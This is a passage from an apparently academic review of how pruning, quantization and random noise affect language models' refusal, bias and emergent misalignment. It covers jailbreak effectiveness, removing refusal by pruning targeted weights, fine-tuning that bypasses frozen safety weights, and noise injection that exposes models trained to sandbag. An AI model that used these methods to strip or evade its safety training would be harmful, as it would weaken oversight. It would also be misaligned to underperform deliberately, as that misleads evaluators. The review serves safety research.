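At 50% sparsity, Mistral still predicted text almost as well as before but gave nearly twice as many stereotyped answers. Gemma's perplexity rose by almost half, while its share of stereotyped answers stayed the same. If the ability that degrades first is the less deeply encoded one, then avoiding stereotypes would be shallower than general language ability in Mistral and deeper in Gemma. That could be true, since the two models were trained differently. But the difference could also come from their starting points, because Mistral already gave a stereotyped answer more than a quarter of the time before pruning and may have been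 close to giving one in many other cases.

Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer from the original models did so at 70% sparsity. They interpret these answers as new biases. Guessing is a simpler explanation for Gemma, which at that sparsity chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, close to random choice among three options. Mistral chose the stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time, well above chance, which is much better evidence that pruning can make a model that had held back from stereotyped answers prefer them.

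The researchers call their main finding a "Smart Pruning Paradox" because Wanda preserves language ability best but amplifies bias most. This holds for Mistral at 50% sparsity, where removing the smallest weights raised perplexity more than Wanda did but produced fewer stereotyped answers. In Phi-3.5-mini, Wanda did better on both measures. Random pruning destroyed the models' language ability and left their answers near chance, so its low bias relative to Mistral's 51.9% is not evidence that the models kept their restraint.

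Wu and Semenova (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models with eleven compression methods and found that stable overall bias scores could hide large, opposing shifts for different groups. A stable overall score could therefore suggest that a behavior is deeply encoded even when compression has made the model more prejudiced against one group and less against another.

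Wu and Semenova report a similar conflict over facts. Compression reduced the models' retention of widely known facts proportionally more than that of obscure ones. Wang and Bagci found that facts with rarer answers failed first. If early failure meant shallow encoding, the two results would conflict on whether repetition in pretraining makes a fact's encoding deeper or shallower.

### Rounding activations while the weights stay intact

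Some compression methods leave the weights unchanged and shrink the KV cache instead. For every earlier token, this cache stores two lists of numbers at each layer, called keys and values, which the model's attention layers use to draw on the earlier text. The cache grows with the length of a conversation, so developers often round its numbers to save memory.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measures the share of a model's original refusals that became compliant after its KV cache was quantized, across eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits and lost 90.3% of its refusals at 4 bits, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2% at 4 bits. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B collapsed only at 2 bits, losing 58.1% and 91.8% respectively. Gemma had lost only 0.8% at 3 bits.

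Quantizing only the activations leaves the fine-tuning change ΔW exactly as training left it. Rounding cannot have erased that change, so the test does not measure how firmly the weights store a behavior. The rounding errors arise as the model runs and vary with the text. If refusal fails, the computation behind it could not tolerate that much noise at that point. Its tolerance may depend on small margins or on how the activations are scaled.

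The study compared how quantization affected refusal and other abilities, and the results differed by model. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, so refusal failed before general prediction did. Qwen's perplexity rose about 1,800-fold at 6 bits, and its score for following instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so the damage extended well beyond refusal. LLaMA's perplexity rose to 31.0 at 3 bits, but only 1.7% of its refusals disappeared.

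At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. The model had lost much of its ability to distinguish unsafe prompts from harmless ones.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B conflict most clearly with the weight tests. Rounding the cache to 4 bits makes its refusal look shallow, but the model kept 93% of its safety score when von Rad and colleagues rounded its weights to 4 bits with AWQ. The safety score is a broader measure than lost refusals, but the gap seems too large for that difference to explain.

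Refusal can fail after quantization partly because channels, or positions in a list of activations, share a scale. If one channel ranges from −30 to 30 and another from −1 to 1, a single 4-bit scale for both has a rounding step of 60 / 15 = 4, which removes most of the variation in the second channel. If refusal depends on that channel, it can fail even though the larger channel's signal is well preserved.

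Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced Gemma's lost refusals at 2 bits from 92.0% to 2.7%. Finer scales barely helped Qwen at 4 bits, but keeping the cache for its first two layers at full precision reduced its lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%. Neither repair changed the weights, so these differences cannot reflect how deeply training had encoded refusal.

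## Separating the effect of compression from that of any equal disturbance

Most audits compare a compressed model only with its original, which cannot show why refusal changed. A 4-bit copy may refuse less because almost any change to the weights as large as the rounding error would weaken refusal in that model, because this particular rounding error happened to push it toward compliance, or because some borderline replies changed by chance. Only the first explanation would suggest that training encoded refusal shallowly. Testing it requires perturbing the original model's weights in other ways by the same amount as the rounding error.

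Kaya ran this test on refusal in three small chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In 2024, Gong and colleagues had already compared how quantization and artificial noise affect general task performance. The two had similar effects in some model families and different effects in others.

### Replies that change by chance

Kaya first measured how often replies change when the model is barely altered. Rounding to 8 bits left the three models' predictions of reference text nearly unchanged. Yet when Kaya started each reply with a few compliant words, the judge's label differed between the original and the 8-bit copy on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. Changes in the two directions nearly canceled out, so the harmful-compliance rates moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all within sampling error. Kaya attributes the changed labels to tiny errors that can alter one early token,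 which can then change whether the rest of the reply complies.

Chat programs usually choose tokens partly at random, which causes even more flips. Two runs sampled this way from the same full-precision weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A full-precision run and a 4-bit run disagreed only slightly more often, on 18.1% and 19.4%. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling settings and found that 18% to 28% of the prompts drew a refusal under some settings and compliance under others.

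Counting changed replies therefore exaggerates the effect of compression. Kaya instead took only the prompts where two versions differed and used paired tests to check whether the changes went in one direction more often than chance would explain. Some of the results on rounded KV caches count only refusals that turned into compliance, so chance flips could account for part of the smaller losses, such as Mistral's 15.2%, but could hardly account for Qwen's 90.3%.

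Flips can also occur when the weights don't change. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested two models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that choose an answer from a fixed list. Restarting the server, switching programs or changing how many requests ran together altered at most 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Rounding to 8 bits altered 0.88% to 2.12%, and rounding to 4 bits altered 3.50% to 5.79%. If chat models are similar, numerical differences between programs are far too small to explain the drops of 50 points or more that Kadadekar found in some 4-bit formats. Differences in how the programs format a request could still explain them.

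### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya's main test used 562 harmful requests, each followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Refusal is weakest in this situation, so any erosion should be easiest to detect. According to the automatic judge, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, an increase of 6.2 points. The two versions differed on 101 prompts, and the 4-bit version gave the harmful reply on 68 of them. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). The other two models did not shift significantly.

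In a second test, the models wrote their own openings in reply to 400 jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% at full precision to 34.8% at 4 bits (10.3 points before rounding), but by only 1.3 points at 8 bits. The 4-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 3.8 points, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Qwen2.5-3B did not shift significantly.

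The change in Llama depended on who wrote the first words of its replies. When Kaya started the replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a generic, agreeable phrase, the difference between the original and the 4-bit copy nearly disappeared. A test with only one kind of opening would have found only one of the two shifts.

The number of bits per weight did not predict which compressed copies would shift in their harmful-compliance rate. Two formats that both use 5.00 bits per weight, counting their stored scales, changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate by +4.1 and −1.2 points. Damage to general prediction did not predict the shifts either. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, did the most damage to Qwen2.5-3B's predictions of ordinary text but changed its harmful-compliance rate by only −0.7 points.

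### Mirroring, scaling and shuffling the error

To find out whether the size of the rounding error E explained these shifts, Kaya built models with the weights

W + aE,

where W stands for the full-precision weights. Setting a to 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy. Setting it to −1 gives a mirror image, in which every weight moves equally far in the opposite direction. Kaya also made three copies that shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three that replace them with Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) of the same overall size. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, for the model and setting in which each shift appeared.

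| Disturbance | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| a = −1 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| a = ½ | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| a = 1, the 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| a = 2 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The response to a is nearly linear, with a slope of +4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B. At half the real error, Llama's compliance had already dropped by 5.8 points, but its ability to predict text had barely changed, so a perplexity check would probably not have revealed the problem.

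The approximation used earlier for the unlearning loss also shows why the mirror image is useful. If the compliance rate varies smoothly with the weights, its shift is about

a · gᵀE + ½a² · EᵀHE,

where g and H are now the slope and curvature of the compliance rate. The first term changes sign when the error does, and the second does not. Half the difference between the real copy and its mirror image isolates the first term, which is +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. Half their sum isolates the second, at +1.6 and −3.3 points. In a model that almost any disturbance would push toward compliance, the second term would be large and positive. It is smaller than the first in both models, and in Llama it points toward less compliance.

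The random errors support the same conclusion. They are equally likely to point either way along any slope, so the first term averages out over many draws, leaving the model's general tendency. For both models, that tendency was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kaya concludes that each shift came from the specific rounding error, not from its size.

This conclusion is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen's real shift is nearly three standard deviations from the average of its six random results, while Llama's is less than two from the average of its own six. The standard deviation is about 2 points for Qwen, hardly more than sampling error alone would produce, and about 5 points for Llama. Three of Llama's six random errors caused significant shifts individually, two toward refusal and one toward compliance, so Llama's compliance seems sensitive to many errors of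 this size, with effects that cancel on average. Kaya ran the full set of controls only in the two cases where a shift had already appeared, which makes the real error more likely to look unusual beside them.

Llama may also have a slight general tendency toward refusal, but six draws are too few to establish this. All three shuffled errors lowered its compliance, by an average of about 5 points. MXFP4 lowered compliance by 16.0 points, even though its rounding error is nearly orthogonal to the default format's (cosine similarity of 0.07). Two other 4-bit formats, AWQ and Q4_K_M, produced small, insignificant increases in compliance.

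All three models are small. Except in a few extra runs, each gave one reply per prompt, always choosing the most likely token. Kaya was the only human annotator and labeled only the replies that began with compliant words, so the evidence for Llama's shift comes from automatic judges. The drop was smaller, at 7.2 points, under a second judge that classified whether replies were unsafe.

### Movement along the refusal direction

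Kaya also tested whether rounding affects behavior by moving a model's internal activations along the refusal direction. Activations for refused and accepted requests differ along this direction, and it influences whether the model refuses. Kaya measured how far each model's activations lay along it just before the model began to write. If rounding works this way, copies with lower values should comply more.

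The two main results fit. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied more than the original, and its value was 0.80 lower than the original's, while the value for its mirror image was 0.13 higher. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less than the original, and its value was 0.13 higher, while the value for its mirror image was 0.13 lower.

Other copies did not fit this pattern. One Gaussian error lowered Qwen's value by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither significantly raised compliance. On the jailbreak prompts, the value for Qwen's ordinary 4-bit copy was 1.42 lower than the original's, yet the copy's behavior did not shift significantly. The correlation between this measure and compliance was −0.44 across 15 versions of Qwen, which was not statistically significant, and −0.54 across 14 versions of Llama, which was barely significant (p = 0.047). Doubling Llama's rounding error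 produced the largest drop in compliance, but moved the activations in the direction that should have increased it.

One possible reason is that the measurement covers only part of the path from prompt to reply. Disturbing all the weights also changes the later layers that respond to the refusal direction, which may move the threshold at which the model switches from refusing to complying. An average over prompts could also hide which requests account for the change. A large change on requests that the model refuses firmly would not alter its behavior, while a small change on borderline requests could flip many replies. Either way, an audit that tracked only this internal measure would have flagged several copies whose behavior was essentially unchanged.

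### How compression moves the margins

Almeida Felicio and Wu and colleagues give apparently conflicting accounts of how compression flips decisions. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 disturbed copies of 19 models. The disturbances included quantization, pruning, layer removal and plain Gaussian noise. For small disturbances, the share of token choices that flip is roughly

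ρ(0) · E|Δm| / 2,

where ρ(0) is the density of decisions with margins close to zero and E|Δm| is the average size of the change in margin. The factor of ½ is there because compression pushed margins down about as often as up, and only a push toward the threshold can flip a decision. If ρ(0) is 0.1 per unit of margin and the average change is 0.4 units, about 2% of choices flip.

After Almeida Felicio matched disturbances by how much they changed a model's predictions, the number of flips differed little between types of disturbance. On this evidence, the number of flips reflects how large a disturbance was and how many decisions were already close, and gives almost no indication of whether compression caused the disturbance. The tests used ordinary text, mathematics and knowledge questions, so they do not show whether refusals behave the same way.

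Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, argue that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this account predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Proportional shrinkage cannot flip a decision by itself, because 80% of a positive margin is still positive. It can, however, leave more decisions within reach of random error. If a margin shrinks to a fraction c of its original size and also picks up noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of a flip becomes

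Φ(−c|m| / σ).

For a margin of two σ, noise alone flips 2.3% of decisions, while noise combined with 20% shrinkage flips 5.5%.

Both accounts may be right. Almeida Felicio measured the direction of the changes only for close decisions, where proportional shrinkage would be tiny and hard to distinguish from noise. Shrinkage would matter more for decisions with large margins, and the noise formula predicts too few flips among those. In one 4-bit model used as a judge, Shewale and colleagues predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip and observed 37.6%. The flips included decisions with margins of three to five σ.

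The same thing seems to happen with refusal. In a 2026 workshop paper, Razan and Shivam used the margins of the first token in each reply to compare real errors from 4-bit compression with random weight noise. According to Kaya's summary, the noise model predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were the ones that had been weakest at full precision.

Different compression methods also tend to cause errors on the same inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues) compared 50 pairs of methods at 3 to 4 bits and found that their errors on passages of web text were strongly correlated (0.82 on average). If this extends to refusal, a prompt's vulnerability may depend mainly on the model and the prompt, while whether the response flips to refusal or to compliance may depend on the particular error. Two audits could then find the same vulnerable requests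 and still disagree about whether compression makes a model safer.

### Random noise and the safety basin

Testing a model with many random disturbances is an older idea than Kaya's study. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" after moving the weights of four chat models in random directions. Safety collapsed abruptly at the basin's edge, while general ability declined gradually. They score a model by its average safety over the whole range:

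average of [100 − H(α)] for α between −0.5 and 0.5,

where H is the harmful-compliance rate in percent and α is the size of the disturbance as a fraction of each layer's size. The four models complied with between 0.19% and 2.5% of harmful requests when undisturbed, but their scores differed more clearly. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaging over three directions gave nearly the same score as averaging over eight.

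The 4-bit error in Kaya's models was about 0.09 on this scale, so most of the range is well above the error that ordinary 4-bit rounding causes. A model could score poorly because its basin ends at 0.3 and still be unaffected by 4-bit compression.

Peng and colleagues also found that slight random changes to the weights greatly reduced the success of jailbreak prompts that others had designed for Llama 2 and Vicuna. A prompt tuned to one exact set of weights may stop working after almost any change. When light pruning or rounding makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks, the cause may therefore be the prompts' sensitivity to weight changes rather than the model's safety training.

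The measured size of a basin also depends on which directions researchers try. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, showed with 99% confidence that at least 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score intact at a given noise level. But a short step in the most damaging direction they found destroyed all the abilities they tested. In their Llama and Qwen models, safety tolerated about as much random noise as basic language ability did, while coding failed earlier. By the depth argument, safety would be as deeply encoded as basic language in those models, and coding would be less deeply encoded than either.

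Many noise experiments start from a model that almost never complies with harmful requests. Its compliance rate can hardly fall, so the rate will rise and safety will appear to erode even if noise flips responses between refusal and compliance with no preferred direction. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) reported such erosion from noise in a model's activations, but did not match the noise to any quantizer's error. In Kaya's jailbreak test, Llama's compliance rate started at 45.0%, so it could rise or fall.

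Another comparison suggests that rounding can weaken refusal more than its general damage to the model would imply. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights and with several levels of random noise.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7 |
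| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7 |

Rounding did the least damage to text prediction, yet by the measure shown it raised harmful compliance more than any level of weight noise. By two other measures, rounding raised compliance more than the weaker noise levels did but less than the strongest. The noise did not match the rounding error in size or in its spread across layers, so the table cannot show that rounding errors in general are especially harmful to refusal. It is consistent with Kaya's finding that a particular error can have an effect that does not show up in perplexity.

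Noise can also expose an ability that a model is hiding. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to the weights of models prompted or fine-tuned to underperform on purpose. The models' scores could rise considerably. Random noise is unlikely to create an ability, so it must have disrupted the underperformance while leaving the ability largely intact. For the fine-tuned models, this is the pattern we would expect from a superficial patch under the depth argument, but the noise that produced it was unrelated to compression.

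### Broad and narrow misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment offers some support for a link between stability and generality, which is another sense of depth. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared this broad change with one that affects only the subject of the training examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the broad change much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

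If the broad solution also tolerates larger changes to the weights, the behavior that appears in more situations is more stable, as the depth argument predicts. But the broad solution may be more stable only because it is simpler. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and nothing else," and more settings of the weights may implement it. Tolerance would then reflect simplicity, as it may in the compressibility results of Urdshals and colleagues.

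Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule when training on financial advice. No run produced a model that clearly behaved better on other subjects while fitting the training examples equally well.

A broad behavior might survive a lot of random noise in the weights and still be reversed by a small amount of targeted training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost at once, though most of this effect came from differences in reply length. With reply lengths equalized, further training could still move models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

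### One copy or many

A single compressed copy is weak evidence of how a model responds to disturbances in general. Suppose a share p of all disturbances of a given size would leave refusal intact. If the rounding error were a random draw, a researcher could conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 5% when the copy still refused, or at most 95% when it stopped refusing. To be 99% confident that p exceeds 90%, the researcher would need 44 random disturbances in a row that left refusal intact.

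A set of matched perturbations gives more information. Their average effect measures whether the model tends toward compliance or refusal under any disturbance, and their spread measures how sensitive it is. Comparing the compressed copy with them shows whether its rounding error was unusual. Six random draws are too few to judge this, because even an ordinary error has a one-in-seven chance of being the most extreme of the seven. With 19 draws, the chance is one in twenty. The computing time is manageable for small models, since all of Kaya's logged runs together took about 108 hours on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory.

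In the earlier example, two chat models comply with 4% of harmful requests at full precision, but one of them complies with half at 4 bits. If both came from the same base model, a researcher could add the same random errors to each and repeat the test with errors of several sizes. If the model that failed at 4 bits still complied with about 4% of requests under nearly all of these errors, its particular rounding error would be the cause, and a different 4-bit format might avoid the problem. If most of the errors raised its compliance toward half, its refusal would be unstable in general. The researcher would still have to compare the two models' margins before attributing that instability to how training stored refusal.

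## Removing chosen weights to test whether a behavior is separable

In targeted pruning, researchers set to zero only the weights that matter most to one behavior, then check what else the model has lost. Rounding errors and random noise, by contrast, disturb the whole network. Routine pruning removes the weights that matter least, which developers find with methods such as Wanda.

If removing the chosen weights eliminates the behavior but leaves other abilities intact, the behavior is separable and, by that measure, shallow. A separable behavior can still survive compression. For example, refusal might depend on a few thousand weights that serve no other purpose, yet persist after 4-bit rounding because rounding changes each weight only slightly. Rounding can also flip a behavior that isn't separable, because it shares all its weights with general ability, if the behavior's margins are small.

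### Scoring each weight

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether harmful output depends on its own set of weights by pruning weights that help chat models give harmful answers.

They began with a set of harmful requests and harmful replies. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a reply, so a higher loss means a less likely reply. The score of each weight W is

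W · ∂L/∂W,

averaged over the examples. The slope ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by approximately −W · ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed. If the score is negative, removing the weight makes the harmful reply less likely. If it is positive, the weight was holding the reply back.

Some earlier pruning methods ignore the sign of a weight's score, because their purpose is only to identify which weights matter. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign and remove only weights with negative scores. They also score every weight on ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and exempt the weights that matter most for those instructions.

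An invented example with four weights shows why both steps are necessary.

| Weight | Value | Slope of harmful-reply loss | Score | Score on ordinary tasks, sign ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.40 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.36 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.009 | 0.01 |

Only A qualifies for removal. Removing it should raise the loss on the harmful reply by about 0.40. A method that ignored the sign would rank C second and remove it too, and the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving a rise of only 0.04. Removing B would make the harmful reply less likely but would also damage ordinary tasks. D is the largest weight but has almost no effect on the reply.

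The score can miss redundant weights. If either of two weights is enough to produce a reply, removing one changes almost nothing, so both may score near zero even though removing both would destroy the behavior. A behavior that training stored redundantly could therefore appear to have no weights of its own.

### What the pruned models lost

Orgad and colleagues pruned chat versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (14 and 32 billion). They removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or at most 80,000 in the Llama model. A classifier rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and useful the reply was.

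A jailbreak that combined translation with role-play produced average scores of 0.15 to 0.34 before pruning and at most 0.002 afterwards. Another jailbreak, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, remained more effective against Llama, where its score fell from 0.425 to 0.239. It scored at most 0.021 on either pruned Qwen model. The models largely kept their general ability after pruning, with the largest drop in following instructions.

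Part of the improvement came from extra refusals. The pruned Llama model refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models often apologized and then answered anyway. To test whether pruning had also weakened the harmful output itself, the researchers disabled refusal and started each reply with harmful text. Under these conditions, pruning lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned models often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Pruning had therefore damaged more than the decision to comply, but about half of Llama's harmful output remained.

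Two controls show that the choice of weights mattered. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network left both harmful output and general ability essentially unchanged. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful output, but by less than removing the top ones, especially in the Qwen models. Harmful output seems to depend on different weights to varying degrees, with no sharp cutoff. By contrast, Elluru and colleagues found that the components they had chosen in a vision-language model were no more necessary to refusal than random ones.

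The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge with the same method. As accuracy on trivia questions fell, harmful output fell roughly in proportion, so the method does not make every ability look separable. Trivia covers a wide range of facts, though, and a narrower ability might have been easier to isolate.

Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm also affected other kinds. For example, removing the weights that scored highest on requests for malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had excluded requests that belonged to both the scoring category and the tested category. If the models had learned each kind of harmful reply separately, the effect would be unlikely to carry over.

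### Producing harm and recognizing it

A model that can no longer write harmful replies after pruning may still be able to identify harmful requests and explain why they are harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested pruned models on both tasks. They had to supply the opening words of each answer because the models otherwise refused many of these questions too.

Llama's explanations scored 4.2 out of 5, down only slightly from 4.6, and those of the 14-billion-weight Qwen model scored 3.9, down from 5.0. An average score would understate the damage to recognition. Llama still labeled nearly every harmful request as harmful, but it mislabeled 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%. Qwen mislabeled 8% of harmless requests, up from none.

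Production and recognition are therefore partly separate. The researchers could remove Qwen's ability to recognize harm without much effect on its other abilities, but every attempt in Llama also damaged factual accuracy and coherence. The same ability can apparently be separable in one model but not in another.

Refusal and harmful output were more clearly separable, since the researchers could disable either one and leave the other working. Refusal also extended through less of the network. Removing refusal weights from only a run of neighboring layers, 11% to 16% of each model, had the same effect as removing them from every layer. For harmful output, the full effect required half of Llama's layers, and no contiguous half of either Qwen model was enough.

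Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much, but not all, of the harmful output in the pruned models, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Some replies had the headings and steps of a harmful answer but nothing a person could use, and the automatic classifier often scored them almost as high as the original model's replies. A judge that rated only what a reply added to its supplied opening gave the pruned models lower scores.

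### How separability grew in Olmo 3

Orgad and colleagues also ran the test on copies of Olmo 3 7B from six stages of training. For each copy, they looked for the greatest reduction in harmful output they could get while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. The table shows results for replies that began with harmful text. The refusal figures also include replies that only warned about harm.

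| Training stage | Reduction in harmful output (%) | Refusals and warnings before → after pruning (%) | Reduction with refusal disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 37.1 | 33 → 8 | not tested |
| Mid-training | 46.4 | 45 → 13 | not tested |
| Long-context training | 70.4 | 50 → 58 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 46 → 96 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 79 → 99 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 87 → 99 | 72.8 |

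The first three stages precede fine-tuning for chat. In the two earliest copies, pruning reduced harmful output only modestly and made warnings less common. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful output by 82.4% but raised refusals and warnings to 96%. With refusal disabled, harmful output fell by only 38.5%, so pruning at that stage mainly strengthened refusal.

After DPO, pruning reduced harmful output by 83.1% even with refusal disabled. When the researchers allowed a 10-point drop in trivia accuracy, pruning reduced harmful output by 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after reinforcement learning, but still only 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that safety training first adds a removable refusal step and later concentrates harmful output in a small set of weights.

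The order is surprising because Latif and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers in this series of models, and that DPO slightly reversed it. DPO therefore did the most to reorganize harmful output but did nothing to improve refusal of plain requests. A study that measured only behavior would not have detected this reorganization.

The reorganization made harmful output easier to remove, but it did not make the unpruned models less harmful once refusal was disabled. Their harmfulness scores were then 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.64 after DPO and 0.62 after reinforcement learning.

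It is less certain that DPO caused the change. The copies also differ in the amount and type of data they were trained on, and Orgad and colleagues say that a controlled experiment is needed. DPO might also have made the harmful replies more alike in style, so that removing a few weights disrupted more of them. The trivia limit was fairly generous too, since a loss of 5 points is more than a tenth of the 33% to 45% that the Olmo copies scored before pruning.

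Results from other models give mixed support. Within the same trivia limit, pruning reduced harmful output by 47.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 92.2% in the chat version. With refusal disabled, the reduction was only 12.2% in Mistral's chat model, which had no explicit safety training. In Qwen, however, the reductions were already about 93% in the base models, compared with 94% to 96% in the chat versions. The researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining text contained refusals, because its base models refused or warned in 40% to 48% of replies. That is plausible, but it would mean that later training contributed little to the effect in Qwen.

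Separability also depends on model size. The researchers could not separate harmful output from general ability in a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion weights, and could do so in one with 7 billion only by significantly reducing that ability. The 14- and 32-billion versions were the most separable. A difference in separability between two models may therefore reflect their sizes rather than their safety training.

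### Removing the broad part of emergent misalignment

Orgad and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice, and used those models' replies to score the weights. Then they removed the highest-scoring weights from the original model and fine-tuned it again.

The pruned models learned to give the narrow bad advice about as well as unpruned ones, even on the examples used to choose which weights to remove. But they gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Removing weights chosen with one kind of bad advice often limited the spread of misalignment from another kind, while removing random weights did not. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, removing the weights chosen with sports advice also significantly reduced coding ability.

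This adds to the results of Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, who could not produce a clearly narrower model by changing the learning rate schedule. Training may tend toward the broad solution partly because certain weights make it easy to reach. If so, a behavior can have general effects even when that generality depends on a small, removable part of the network.

Removing the weights behind harmful replies only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment. The two behaviors therefore seem to depend largely on different weights, although both involve harmful text.

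### The weights that refusal depends on

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined refusal in Llama 2 chat models. Removing about 3% of the weights raised compliance with harmful requests from roughly zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%.

The loss of ability may be larger than it sounds. Three of the tests have two answer choices and three have four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove almost two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Another version of the experiment, which removed patterns extending across whole weight matrices, gave stronger evidence for separability. In one case, compliance with harmful requests under ordinary use rose to 71% with no measurable loss of accuracy.

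Refusal also depends on weights that are important to other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important to refusal without sparing those important to general ability, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The 3% are the weights that are important to refusal but contribute little to general ability, and they are only part of what produces a refusal.

Wei and colleagues compared this approach with linear probes trained on the activity of individual attention heads (parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens). Probes on more than half of the 1,024 heads distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing weights by their scores. Many heads carry information about harm that refusal does not specifically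 depend on, so an accurate probe is weak evidence about which parts produce the behavior.

If refusal were contained in the weights that pruning identified, freezing those weights should preserve it during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on ordinary instructions while freezing the weights most important to safety. In the longest runs, harmful compliance reached 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with two-thirds of all weights frozen. Freezing helped more in the shortest runs, where it reduced harmful compliance from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original refusal mechanism. Frozen weights still receive input from the rest of the network, and that input can change so that they no longer trigger a refusal.

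### A choice between fulfilling and refusing

Li and Kim argue in their superficial safety alignment hypothesis that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling and refusing requests. If so, a small part of the network could control that choice. To test this, they sorted the units of Llama chat models into those that mattered only to safety, only to general ability, to both or to neither.

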